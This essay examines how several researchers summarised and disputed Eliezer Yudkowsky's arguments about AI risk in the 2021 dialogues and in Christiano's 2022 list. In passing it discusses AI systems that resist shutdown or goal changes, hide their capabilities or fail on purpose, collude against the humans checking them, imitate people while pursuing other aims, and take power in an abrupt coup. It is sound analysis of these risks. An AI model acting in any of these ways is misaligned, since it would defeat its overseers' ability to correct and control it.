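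Soares had also asked Ngo to paraphrase Yudkowsky's argument during that session, because he suspected that the two had misunderstood each other. Ngo said that people will build AIs to do very difficult tasks by searching over many options. Such an AI "will need to be able to" search in a general and flexible way, so confining the search to safe areas will be very hard. Yudkowsky objected that "need" was too strong, since very little is necessary for every possible AI. He said someone could in principle build a system that drives red cars and cannot drive blue ones, but the first red-car driver that training finds will probably drive blue cars too. Soares, who was checking whether Ngo had followed the argument, thought the paraphrase was good and concluded that the misunderstanding he suspected had not happened.

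### The second document and the "MIRI ITT"

Ngo's next summary, dated 10 September, was longer, and Yudkowsky left ten comments on it, some of them minor. Ngo had called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping, and Yudkowsky changed this to "a concept" that some people have had trouble with. He said the list of such concepts seemed endless, and that he had not talked about this one much until people started arguing. He also changed "the core skill" to "a core skill".

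In several comments, Yudkowsky changed Ngo's flat statements into statements about defaults, or about what Yudkowsky himself did not know how to do. Where Ngo had written that the AI's search would be very hard to constrain, Yudkowsky preferred "I don't currently see how to". Ngo had also restated Yudkowsky's argument as a claim that no training regime leads an AI to spend 99% of its time on its assigned problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky limited this claim to the training regimes people will come up with first, in the three months to two years before somebody else destroys the world.

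Yudkowsky said he didn't know why people kept depicting him as a fatalist. He imagined a textbook from the future that explained all the methods that really work, and said people could use it to build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He wanted to keep in mind that what he found difficult might turn out to be easy, because that was a major possible source of hope.

Yudkowsky also corrected the substance of Ngo's summaries. Ngo had listed evolution, reinforcement learning and planning as sources of consequentialism in living things, and Yudkowsky said evolution was the ultimate source of the other two. Ngo thought planning makes people more consequentialist, especially when they know about utility functions, which score outcomes by how much someone wants them. Yudkowsky said knowing about utility functions has very little effect on how well people do things.

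Ngo had also ended one paragraph by quoting Yudkowsky asking whether he could explain how he knew something and saying he was really not sure. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had then tried at length to explain it anyway. Ngo deleted the quotation, which was accurate but gave a false idea of how much Yudkowsky was willing to explain.

The longest comment was about a thought experiment. An outcome pump is an imaginary device that selects futures in which a chosen outcome occurs and takes whatever action leads to them. Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky found it "particularly helpful". Yudkowsky changed this to "attempted explanatory", because he thought most readers had not understood it. He was puzzled by how often Ngo treated whatever he had "said a sentence about" as "the Key Thing". He thought this resembled a deeper failure by many effective altruists to pass "the MIRI ITT", meaning an ideological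 Turing test for MIRI's views. (Effective altruists are people in a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time.)

Yudkowsky offered two explanations, both of which he called uncharitable, for why people say that MIRI thinks highly of some unimpressive idea. One is that saying so makes MIRI look like a group of weirdos who became obsessed with the idea. The other is that it makes the disagreement more comfortable for the people saying it. They only have to politely let MIRI try to persuade them that the idea is important, and don't have to consider that MIRI may be discussing a minor point only because they themselves are stuck on it. He conceded that believing other people are stuck on a minor point can be just as flattering, and doesn't make a person right.

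Ngo replied two days later but did not address the remarks about status. He said he had emphasised the outcome pump because it resembled the time-travel story that Yudkowsky said had made the idea click for him, and consequentialism because it kept coming up, at first as "deep problem-solving patterns". He accepted that Yudkowsky talks most about whatever the other person doubts, and asked what role consequentialism played if it was not very central.

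That was a fair question, because a conclusion can depend on an idea even if the idea takes up most of a conversation only because the other person doubts it. Yudkowsky's argument that any AI able to save the world will be dangerous seems to need his claims about consequentialism, even if he finds them obvious. Ngo was wrong to write that Yudkowsky thought the idea was special, but he had good reason to think it was important to the argument.

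Ngo repeated the same kinds of mistake partly because he was writing quickly. He had already written the new document when Yudkowsky accepted the phrase "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky began commenting on the document only minutes later. Still, Yudkowsky had by then objected several times to unconditional wording, so correcting one sentence clearly did not prevent the same mistake in later ones.

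### How Yudkowsky treated Soares's summary

On 12 September, Soares, a close colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote up what he thought Yudkowsky had been trying to say and asked him whether it was on track. This is a useful comparison, because if Yudkowsky had corrected Soares as often as he corrected Ngo, his corrections to Ngo would be weak evidence of how well outsiders understand him.

Soares's first claim was that "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He argued that saving the world probably takes a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes, because otherwise people could just start doing it. He then imagined a plan for getting rich and famous by founding a company, which works nearly every time anyone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan must have ways of dealing with whatever goes wrong, perhaps including superhumanly good methods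 for finding competitors' weak points. Such a plan is scary even if whatever wrote it has no goals of its own, because its methods for handling problems would work just as well for a different goal.

He then argued that any plan good enough to work is consequentialist in practice. If GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, wrote a plan for saving the world, the plan would fail because its steps would interfere with each other. Soares gave the example of a plan that has someone trade five oranges for two apples, then those two apples for four oranges, which loses an orange for nothing. The steps of a plan that works all push in the same direction, like the light in a laser, but this doesn't determine which direction that is.

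Soares used the laser analogy to explain why it is hard to build an AI that people can shut down. A laser can hit a distant target only if something refocuses it in fog and redirects it when it meets a mirror. Shutting an AI down is like scattering the laser, and changing its goals is like putting up a mirror. People want a plan that can overcome every obstacle except these two, which is a strange thing to ask for.

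Yudkowsky quoted this passage and wrote "GOOD ANALOGY", adding that it at least conveyed the point to him, and that he already knew why it was true. The published log contains no other reply from him to the document. He clearly liked the analogy, but the lack of other replies is weak evidence that he agreed with the rest, especially since Soares had said he wouldn't mind if people barely responded.

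Besides understanding Yudkowsky better, Soares had the advantage of writing after he had read the comments on Ngo's summaries, and he included many of the same qualifications in his own. He repeatedly wrote "on Eliezer's view as I understand it", and he had an imaginary Yudkowsky interrupt to say that not every intelligent mind must make coherent plans. Ngo could have avoided some of the corrections by using the same phrases.

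Soares noticed that Yudkowsky "keeps beeping" when Ngo summarised him, and suggested that Ngo say two things outright to stop this:

- Yudkowsky thinks people could build AIs with almost any safety property. He thinks that many of these properties don't appear by default, and that learning to produce them will probably take a worrying amount of time.
- Yudkowsky does not regard consequentialism as particularly central. He sees it as an obvious background fact that many people around him happen to dispute.

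Soares thought Ngo probably understood the first of these already. He told Yudkowsky that "you can't" was quite a reasonable way to summarize the claim that nobody gets a property for free and there isn't time to work out how to get it. He also asked Ngo to accept that the difference between the two phrasings matters, because it separates describing the situation from giving up. So at least one MIRI staff member thought some of the corrections were about wording, not a misunderstanding.

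Yudkowsky did object two days later, in the third conversation that he and Ngo published, to a paraphrase by Soares that made him sound too certain, as Ngo had. Soares said that Yudkowsky seemed confident that there would be no period of "half-capable" AI between systems that memorise shallow patterns and dangerous ones with laser-like planning, and that humanity would not pass through that stage slowly. Yudkowsky replied "that's... allowed?" and asked whether he would have no right to complain to reality if it happened.

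Yudkowsky also corrected how confident he had sounded in his own statements. He had told Ngo that he expected general AI to kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. In November he called this "incautiously put" and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". He had also said he did not feel confident about whether AIs able to greatly increase world economic output would be around for long before the end. In November he thought this understated his confidence, and said he would be very pleasantly surprised if people used such systems for five years. This second correction moved him partly back towards Soares's paraphrase.

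Yudkowsky corrected Soares much less often than Ngo, so some of his corrections to Ngo probably reflect an outsider's mistakes. But the corrections about certainty are poor evidence that Ngo misunderstood, because Soares made the same error and Yudkowsky was also unhappy with his own wording.

### Tallinn and the pit of generality

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, read the logs and restated Yudkowsky's position in different terms. In comments dated 18 to 27 September, he and Yudkowsky discussed the "pit of generality". Tallinn wrote that once an AI gets close enough to the edge of the pit, it is bound to improve catastrophically, whether because it improves itself or because its makers turn up the settings on an experiment.

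Yudkowsky thought this was very probably true of an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and he was less sure about AIs further below that level. He also separated two claims that Tallinn had combined. The first was that a capable enough AI can climb to superintelligence, and the second was that before then there may be a stage where AIs improve quickly just because their makers use more computing power. Tallinn suggested separate names for the two stages, and by the next day they had agreed on a "slide" that leads to an "edge" and then a "fall". Yudkowsky thought the slide could take months or even a couple of years, but he didn't expect the fall to take years.

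Tallinn had worked out a reusable version of the position with Yudkowsky in about a day. It may have helped that Tallinn used his own terms, because Yudkowsky then had to say which parts of the picture he accepted and could not just adjust his own wording.

Tallinn also asked what the time-machine metaphor was for, and whether it meant anything more than a system that searches every possibility with perfect information. Yudkowsky replied that someone who could see it that way was "probably not the audience who needs to be told about time machines". This suggests that Tallinn had understood an idea that Yudkowsky said other people needed homework exercises to learn.

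But Soares's claim that consequentialism is in the plan confused Tallinn. He could not see the difference between a plan and the thinking that produces it, because people's plans often include stopping to think. Yudkowsky rephrased the claim, saying that people can see consequentialism in the course events actually take, whatever anyone or anything intended. Tallinn said this still didn't make sense to him. Yudkowsky had not objected to Soares's claim, but the claim failed to explain the idea to a sympathetic and well-informed reader.

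Soares wrote a second summary on 18 September, mostly to set out points he thought Ngo had been trying to make. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed quite confident about parts of the future "for reasons that don't yet feel explicit". In particular, Yudkowsky seemed to expect dangerous AI to arrive suddenly, in a world much like the present one. Soares guessed that this confidence did not come purely from the concept of consequentialism. He imagined Yudkowsky saying that it came from trying to picture how events would go, and finding that scenarios where dangerous AI arrives suddenly are easy to come up with and sound like history, while other scenarios are rarer and sound like wishful thinking.

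Tallinn called this an excellent summary, but even Soares, who ran MIRI, had to guess where his colleague Yudkowsky's confidence came from. If he guessed right, Ngo was looking for a principle when much of that confidence came from many separate scenarios. Someone could state this in a short summary without giving readers a way to check it.

### Positions Yudkowsky said he didn't hold

On 14 September, Ngo offered a more ambitious interpretation. Yudkowsky had once argued at length that an AI could become vastly more capable by improving its own design, but deep learning then made AI much more capable without this. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction in that argument and was now doing the same with consequentialism.

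Yudkowsky accepted part of the criticism. He said he had been so busy answering the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower progress, that he had not considered how Hanson might be wrong in a more boring way. But he said Ngo was misreading the old argument, which was that self-improvement would take a sufficiently capable AI far beyond the human level, not that it would bring AI to that level. He thought Ngo repeatedly mistook the point where someone else had got stuck for "the one big ultra-central thing".

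In the same conversation, Yudkowsky explained why he cared so much about phrases like "will happen". Ngo had pointed out that the argument about self-improvement works as a forecast only if one assumes nothing else will make it irrelevant first. Yudkowsky agreed, but said people should learn to state such assumptions aloud. Teaching lessons like this was one reason he asked for careful changes of wording in Ngo's summaries.

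The qualifications could affect the substance, as with the word "miracle". Yudkowsky had said people should hold their minds open for a miracle, and Ngo took the word to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening. Yudkowsky meant a good outcome that his model did not predict, and he thought people should prepare to take advantage of one. He put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%, but said this was largely because people were so unprepared to use one. Ngo then said he was much less confident about how much they disagreed.

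On 25 September Ngo wrote out his case, and Yudkowsky objected to some of the positions it attributed to him. Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still far from general intelligence, and thought Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky answered that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He objected only to the idea that an AI could design nanomachinery and still be safe, and Ngo had generalised this objection to other difficult tasks.

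Yudkowsky also objected to how Ngo described his reasoning. Ngo had proposed a detailed explanation of why humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees, based on culture and a range of small adaptations. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's view, which he said extended a trend without explaining its cause. Yudkowsky denied this, saying he never sounded confident about something unless he thought he had a more detailed picture of its causes than the other person did. But he would not publish a list of the abilities that existing AI systems lacked, because it might help someone build general AI.

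Ngo apologised for the incorrect inference and asked how they could make progress without spreading dangerous information. Yudkowsky had told him only that an explanation existed, so Ngo could delete his sentence but not replace it with an accurate one, and correcting more drafts would not have helped.

Yudkowsky also misread Ngo. He had doubted that he could summarise Ngo "in a non-straw way", and he did not write a summary of Ngo's position. On 14 September Soares suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky each paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky said this would be unusually hard because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. Ngo had told him six minutes earlier that he was not recommending helplessness, and only thought that a theory with no successful predictions deserved more caution. They dropped the suggestion.

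Earlier that day, Yudkowsky had tried to summarize Ngo's view in one sentence, saying that Ngo suspected a particular miracle to do with consequentialism. Ngo called this partially correct but too specific, since he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong.

By the end of the third conversation, Ngo thought he had "a pretty reasonable broad outline" of Yudkowsky's views, but he had not changed his own much. In his 25 September write-up, he said he now thought AI risk was higher than he had before, mostly because he had become less optimistic about governments. He found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

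### Yudkowsky's preface

When MIRI prepared the logs for publication, Yudkowsky added a preface dated 6 November, which he said was prompted by "later stumbles in attempts to summarize this dialogue". He also admitted that he had arrived with his own guesses about where people get stuck, so he sometimes seemed to be avoiding the questions Ngo had brought.

In the preface, Yudkowsky asks readers not to describe any idea as his main idea, key point or primary argument. He suggests replacements, such as "Eliezer replied that..." for "Eliezer's main reply is...". Readers can observe what he said but can only guess what he considers most important, and he said such guesses were often wrong. One reason, which he joked was "not necessarily the key idea here", is that what he spends time arguing depends on where his listeners are stuck. He used to argue that superintelligence was possible at all,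 or that an intelligent AI need not have good goals. By 2021 many of the people he talked to accepted these points and were stuck on others.

This is good advice for anyone reporting a conversation, and it would have prevented several of Ngo's mistakes. But readers can't learn from a list of replies which claims MIRI's expectation of disaster depends on. In the document of 12 September, Soares reorganised the argument, supplied his own examples and guessed at the reasoning behind it, and Yudkowsky praised the result. The preface therefore seems stricter than Yudkowsky would be with someone who marked guesses as guesses.

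A reader who commented on the log of the third conversation wrote a summary that follows the preface closely, as a series of short speeches by "R" and "E". The reader called it comically oversimplified and said that neither man had endorsed it. Another reader found it too long. Someone then reduced it to one sentence, writing that the two men disagreed about how hard alignment is and were discussing things that might explain why. Yudkowsky would have had little to object to in that sentence, but it gives none of his reasons.

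### Shah's summary

Rohin Shah, who wrote a regular newsletter on alignment research, took part in some of the later conversations. On 6 November, the date of the preface, he and Yudkowsky emailed each other about Shah's draft summary of the dialogue. Shah asked Yudkowsky and Ngo to check that he was not misrepresenting them, and said that conversations are much harder to summarise than papers.

Shah's draft called an argument Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that description unless he had used it himself. He said he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions, and that "His argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo" would be fine. The version that Shah (2022) published in January uses "His argument in this dialogue".

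Shah gives the argument in four steps. First, people will very probably keep improving AI until they have general AI, and then either it destroys the world or someone uses it for a pivotal act. Second, both outcomes require plans with an enormous impact. Consequentialist reasoning is the simplest way to get such plans, so people will build it first. Third, people are selecting AIs for doing impressive things, which will eventually produce this kind of reasoning but doesn't control what goals it serves. Most goals give an AI reasons to survive and gain power, so catastrophe happens by default. Fourth, none of the proposed methods seems to prevent this.

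Most of this fits the corrections Yudkowsky had given Ngo. Shah presents consequentialism as the simplest way to get powerful plans and catastrophe as the default, but he doesn't call either inevitable. According to Shah, Yudkowsky replied that people could certainly build safer kinds of AI, but that "on our current trajectory" the first general AI probably won't be one of them. Yudkowsky had accepted the same phrase from Ngo.

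Shah goes too far in the third step when he writes that AIs will come to use consequentialist reasoning because it is "the only way to keep doing more impressive stuff". Yudkowsky had told Ngo that very little is universally necessary, and had said he could imagine an AI proving a major theorem by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns. The summary also turns answers to separate questions into a single argument, which the preface discourages. This makes it more useful than a list of replies, because a reader can see which steps depend on others and decide which to reject.

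Shah keeps his own opinion separate from his summary of the argument. He strongly agrees that powerful plans need consequentialist reasoning and that such reasoning is scary, but he thinks there is a reasonable chance that it will serve good enough goals without much effort. He also suspects, marking the guess with "I think", that Yudkowsky expects a sharper change than Shah does between AIs that use many shallow rules and AIs that really plan. Soares had read Yudkowsky in a similar way, and Yudkowsky had protested that reality was allowed to turn out otherwise.

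According to a note in the series of logs that Ngo and Yudkowsky began, Shah later revised and published the summary. The note doesn't record whether Yudkowsky thought the new version was accurate.

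## Christiano's 2022 list of agreements and disagreements

Christiano set out to record his own opinions, whereas Ngo and Shah had tried to state Yudkowsky's argument and asked him to check the result. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, posted in June 2022, Christiano listed 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement, and noted that he stated the disagreements mostly without argument. He was partly responding to "AGI Ruin", and said he had written in the same rambling style.

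Such a list does not prove that its writer understands the other person. Christiano had discussed some of these questions with Yudkowsky before and accepted many of his conclusions, but the two had different reasons for agreeing on one of the most alarming points in the list.

### The same coup for different reasons

In agreement 7, Christiano writes that there is a good chance an AI catastrophe will look like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently take power and people have little opportunity to resist. He thinks people keep replacing this risk with more boring stories that fit what they already believe. He adds that letting AI systems control killer robots might bring the coup forward, but probably by less than a year.

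Christiano's view here resembles Yudkowsky's, but his reasons differ. He expects AI systems to become gradually better at research, including research on AI, and thinks their share of the world's intellectual work could easily go from tiny to a large majority within a few years. The world would then change beyond recognition over some years, or possibly months. This doesn't depend on one machine crossing a threshold, and in disagreement 4 he denies that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold. In disagreement 10 he writes that Yudkowsky strongly expects sharp gains in capability, partly because of a poorly applied analogy with primate evolution.

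Both men therefore take a sudden takeover seriously but disagree about what would make it sudden, and the difference affects what people should do. If Christiano is right, people will have AI systems that help with research well before they have any that could kill everyone. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research, though he grants that this doesn't make the problem go away. If capabilities jump instead, AI systems that can help may not arrive in time. The two men's agreement about the coup doesn't show which of these futures either of them had in mind.

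### Beliefs, attributions and judgements

In his item on self-improvement, Christiano says he believes AI systems will improve AI much as people do, through ordinary research. He says Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can do superhuman work in other fields, including alignment research. Christiano considers this expectation "mostly unjustified".

Yudkowsky could endorse only the attribution as a summary of his views. He is no authority on what Christiano expects, and if he accepted that his own expectation was unjustified, he would be changing his mind rather than approving a summary. Christiano also hedged the attribution, writing that Yudkowsky "appears to expect" this, and that if he doesn't, his arguments about the problem people need to solve appear to be wrong. In eight of the 27 disagreements, Christiano describes what Yudkowsky seems or appears to think.

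The agreements contain even less that Yudkowsky could check. None of the 19 mentions him by name. Christiano states each one as his own belief and attributes it to Yudkowsky only through the heading.

The two agreements about reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour in training, come closest to shared reasons. In agreement 14, Christiano writes that developers probably can't build and train on any reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as it could. He is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter along with the AI. In agreement 15, he adds that an AI trained to maximise a reward does not generally end up wanting the reward. A sufficiently capable AI could have almost any motive and still score well, because scoring well is how it keeps its influence over the world. Its trainers could therefore learn little about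 what it wants from a high score.

Agreement 14 explains how training goes wrong, and it resembles what Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" about the limits of rewards. It is better evidence of understanding than the agreement about the coup. But Shah, a well-informed reader who agreed with almost all of the post, wrote that he did not know exactly what it meant. He guessed that an AI will probably always be able to seize the physical process that calculates its reward and make it give the maximum. Christiano's reply addressed a different item. Until someone settles what agreement 14 means, it is hard to say whether Yudkowsky agrees with it.

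### Learning before the first critical try

Yudkowsky often says that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time they run an AI powerful enough that failure would be irreversible. In disagreement 1, Christiano accepts this claim but accuses Yudkowsky of conflating it with a stronger one, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that point. Christiano rejects the stronger claim.

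Christiano points out that researchers have toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't yet answer, and standards for interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) that they can't yet meet. They can test ideas against all of these. But companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem not much harder.

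The accusation is mainly a judgement of Yudkowsky's reasoning. It implies that Yudkowsky holds the stronger claim at least sometimes, but Christiano cites no passage where he does. Christiano comes closest in disagreement 16, on point 13 of "AGI Ruin". He reads Yudkowsky as arguing there that many alignment problems won't show up in advance because an AI may first learn to look more aligned than it is. Christiano answers that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance too. If they fail to solve it, they die regardless of the other problems, and if they succeed, they can go on to study those problems. He therefore thinks the point hardly changes the overall chance of success.

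That logic seems right, but solving problems one after another takes time, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly said that people will have very little of it. A commenter suggested a middle position. Even if people learned everything that experiments could teach them, this might prevent only the really embarrassing failures, and fatal surprises could still occur every so often once the systems were powerful enough. On this view, Yudkowsky could grant that experiments teach people a lot and remain nearly as pessimistic. He did not respond, but something he later wrote in reply to Kosoy comes close to this position.

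### The picture Christiano could not find

In several of the disagreements, Christiano says he doesn't know what Yudkowsky's claims are based on. In disagreement 2, he writes that Yudkowsky often describes an AI that easily builds nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) and overpowers humanity after a single failure. Christiano thinks this would happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. In reality, he argues, less powerful systems would come first, and they would either kill people in more boring ways or radically advance human research. He says that the "cinematic universe" of Yudkowsky's stories does not seem coherent to him, and that he can't tell whether a more realistic picture underlies them.

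One possible answer is that the earlier systems hide what they can do while they wait for a chance to cause trouble. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often imagines this, and he objects to it in disagreement 3. He argues that developers constantly train AI systems to do things that look impressive, so training should strongly select against any system that holds back. A commenter replied that this selection is far from perfect, and that a very large fraction of powerful systems might arrive at hiding as a strategy. Kosoy later argued more specifically that if developers train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with little, it could fail on purpose in the second field, where there is less training to correct it.

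Another commenter described a view he thought was closer to Yudkowsky's than most people's. He expected language models to remain safer and much less capable than a more brain-like kind of AI, which would learn a model of the world and plan within it. He thought other researchers were already working towards that kind and would eventually succeed. There might be only a couple of years between such systems dominating the field and one of them being able to destroy the world. There might even be no gap, if they performed poorly and attracted little attention until one team solved the last problems, and in that case smooth progress in language models would not be reassuring.

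In a few paragraphs, the commenter gives a coherent reason for expecting a jump, which is the sort of account Christiano had said he couldn't find. But the commenter offered it as his own view, and Yudkowsky did not say whether he shared it, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky expects a jump for that reason.

One possible crux, how soon advanced AI will arrive, is not among the 27 disagreements but came up in a further exchange. One reader said his view was roughly what Christiano would think if Christiano expected advanced AI much sooner. Christiano put the chance of a singularity (roughly, a point where AI makes technological change explosive) at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The reader thought most items on the list would still hold if those dates changed. But he said that someone who gave 50% by 2030 should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings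 and less progress on alignment, and so a significantly higher chance of disaster. If he is right, part of the gap between Christiano's odds of disaster and those of more pessimistic people comes from different views about when advanced AI will arrive.

### Pivotal acts

Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" in disagreement 5. He thinks aligned AI systems could make everyone safer by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. None of these has to be decisive by itself, and he worries that looking for one decisive act gives AI companies an unrealistic picture of what they should do.

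In disagreement 6, Christiano writes that Yudkowsky appears to think the most realistic way to get something like a limit on powerful computers is for an AI lab to gain overwhelming hard power and impose it. Christiano objects that a lab with that much power could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks one would need extreme confidence about the details of politics to prefer this to ordinary policy work, and he sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to have that confidence. He admits that success through policy would be historically unusual, but says its odds still seem much higher than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival.

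Within two years, MIRI had made policy and public communication its main work and was asking for an international halt. Anyone who had used disagreement 6 to predict MIRI's next steps would have been surprised. The attribution may still have been correct in 2022. Yudkowsky may have changed his mind later, or he may have thought policy very unlikely to work and then concluded that every other option was worse.

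### Where Christiano thinks the confidence comes from

Most of the harshest items judge how Yudkowsky reasons, so he couldn't be expected to endorse them, but some also include guesses about the reasons for his views. In disagreement 11, Christiano writes that Yudkowsky seems confident that alignment is difficult largely because of his own experience working on it. Christiano considers this weak evidence, because society has spent very little total effort on the problem and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. For example, MIRI looked for a "coherent formula for corrigibility", meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and didn't find one. Christiano thinks this failure is weak evidence about whether corrigibility is possible.

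Soares had guessed in 2021 that Yudkowsky's confidence came from picturing many scenarios. Soares was discussing how suddenly dangerous AI would arrive, while Christiano was discussing how hard AI is to align. Both explanations may therefore be right, though Yudkowsky confirmed neither.

In disagreement 13, Christiano objects that Yudkowsky treats finding a flaw in one version of an idea as if it showed that a whole line of research will fail. Showing that would require arguing that no version will work, including versions that future researchers haven't thought of. Christiano adds that Yudkowsky is properly open-minded about the many ways a future AI might cause trouble, but much less so about the many things future researchers might try. In the next item, he applies this to interpretability. He agrees that the problem seems hard and that many people are too optimistic about it, but calls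 Yudkowsky "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field".

He also attacks one of the analogies that MIRI's staff have used most, in which evolution selected people for passing on their genes but they ended up wanting other things. In disagreement 18, Christiano says that animal breeding is a better comparison because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks that if people were bred for friendliness and corrigibility, they would quite likely have both qualities at any level of ability seen in people today. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond that. Shah was uncertain what would happen in this experiment. Kosoy thought that breeding friendly people might be much easier than aligning AI, because friendly people already exist, unlike aligned superhuman AI. Christiano clearly understands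 the argument he is rejecting here, whether or not he is right about the analogy.

Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that many effective altruists would fail an ideological Turing test for MIRI's views. At the end of his post, Christiano writes that he doesn't think Yudkowsky could pass one for the people who disagree with him. A commenter who had privately made his own list of disagreements added that Yudkowsky, by his own admission, probably could not pass one for the most promising approaches to alignment.

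### What Yudkowsky endorsed

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied to the post, "Solid contribution, thank you." Yudkowsky answered him, "Agreed explicitly for the record."

This is an unambiguous statement by a member of MIRI's staff, but he agreed only that Christiano had made a solid contribution. He can't have meant that he accepted the whole post, since he would have been conceding that he was "wildly overconfident" and ignorant about interpretability. He also didn't say that Christiano had described his views correctly, and in the same discussion he confirmed that Christiano had got one of them wrong.

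The error was in disagreement 20, where Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky is fairly sure nobody can train a powerful AI by having it copy the way people think, because much of that thinking is hidden. Christiano found this plausible but far from obvious. He said five years of progress in language models had moved him to roughly even odds that imitation would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the economy.

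A commenter said he had read Yudkowsky as rejecting imitation only as a safety proposal. Yudkowsky replied "Yup", and added that people can definitely train powerful systems by imitation. In the limit, he said, they would get a powerful mesa-optimizer that works out how to imitate them. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the goal its trainers intended. Such a system could write exactly what a person would write while thinking in an entirely different way and without sharing that person's aims.

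According to the correction, Yudkowsky's claim is about whether imitation produces safe AI, not whether it produces powerful AI. Christiano's evidence from language models counts against the claim he attributed to Yudkowsky, but much less against the one Yudkowsky holds. The commenter with the private list had made the same mistake, attributing to Yudkowsky the view that training a powerful agent by imitating human thought is impossible. Because two careful critics misread the essay in the same way, the essay itself probably contributed to the mistake.

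Christiano replied that the question was when a misaligned mesa-optimizer would appear relative to superhuman AI. He said a system that was good at both imitating people and solving problems might solve problems by imitating people who are solving them, or might imitate people by solving the problem of how to imitate them. He thought existing language models clearly worked in the first way. It was much easier to get them to solve something by having them copy a person's reasoning than by making the solution necessary for predicting what a person would say. He asked Yudkowsky to say when this would change, and said he would treat each stronger model that still worked by copying as weak evidence that the change would come later.

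In a handful of comments, the two men corrected a misattributed belief and identified a specific disagreement about timing. This is what we would expect if Yudkowsky's reasons are ordinary arguments that a reader can misunderstand at first and later understand. But they could do this only because a third person had noticed the error.

### Attributions nobody settled

Shah also questioned the attribution in disagreement 15, where Christiano complains that Yudkowsky ignores the kind of system people will probably build, which would learn many small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects. In point 11 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky discusses the hope of training an AI on safer tasks millions of times and then having it build nanotechnology. Shah read this point as a dilemma in which an AI trained on weak tasks either is too weak to build nanotechnology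 or has learned the general core of intelligence and will kill people once they ask it to try.

On Christiano's reading, Yudkowsky has overlooked a type of system, while on Shah's, Yudkowsky has an argument that covers that type, and Christiano needs to explain which half of the dilemma such a system escapes. Shah said he wasn't confident in his reading, and nobody from MIRI told them which was correct. He also said that many of Christiano's points were claims about what Yudkowsky thinks and what evidence he relies on. Most of these seemed plausible to Shah, but he had argued with Yudkowsky much less than Christiano had and wasn't confident about them.

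Christiano acknowledges that he may have misread Yudkowsky in disagreement 24, where he objects to Yudkowsky's argument that AI systems set to check one another would instead cooperate against people. Christiano answers that realistic proposals don't depend on the AIs' incentives, because developers can keep training until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. He adds that Yudkowsky may only have been answering "random things people say on the internet". Yudkowsky had similarly warned readers the year before that what he argues depends on where other people are stuck.

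Yudkowsky commented directly on only one of the beliefs that Christiano attributed to him, the one about imitation, and he corrected it. One example is not enough to estimate how often Christiano was wrong about Yudkowsky's views, and Yudkowsky's silence about the rest does not count as approval.

### Kosoy's review

Kosoy reviewed the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022 posts. She was still close to MIRI but not on its staff. Around that time, *Agent Foundations*, from the training programme MATS, listed her as a MIRI research associate, and Will Petillo's introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* described her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI. She has since listed positions at two other research organisations and none at MIRI.

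She thought Christiano's list was a reasonable starting point for understanding the two sides, but found it hard to follow in places because he responds to Yudkowsky without first restating what Yudkowsky believes. That would be a serious fault in a summary, though Christiano never claimed to be writing one.

Kosoy called the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets", names she hoped were ridiculous enough to discourage factions. Prosers, such as Christiano, tend to be more optimistic, expect gradual progress and value experiments on existing systems. Poets tend to be more pessimistic, expect sudden progress and value theory and "solving problems on paper" before they appear in real AI. She counted herself a Poet and treated Yudkowsky as the camp's representative. She traced most of the 27 disagreements to three sources: how fast AI will take off, how promising current alignment methods are, and how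 people should argue about these questions.

On takeoff, Kosoy tried to show that a jump is compatible with Christiano's own model of progress. He had suggested that AI capability x might follow the equation dx/dt = x², whose solution is a hyperbola that rises smoothly but becomes infinite at a finite date. He had also argued that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, so progress stays continuous when the new one overtakes it. Kosoy combined the two ideas by supposing that AI designed specifically for self-improvement follows a second, steeper hyperbola.

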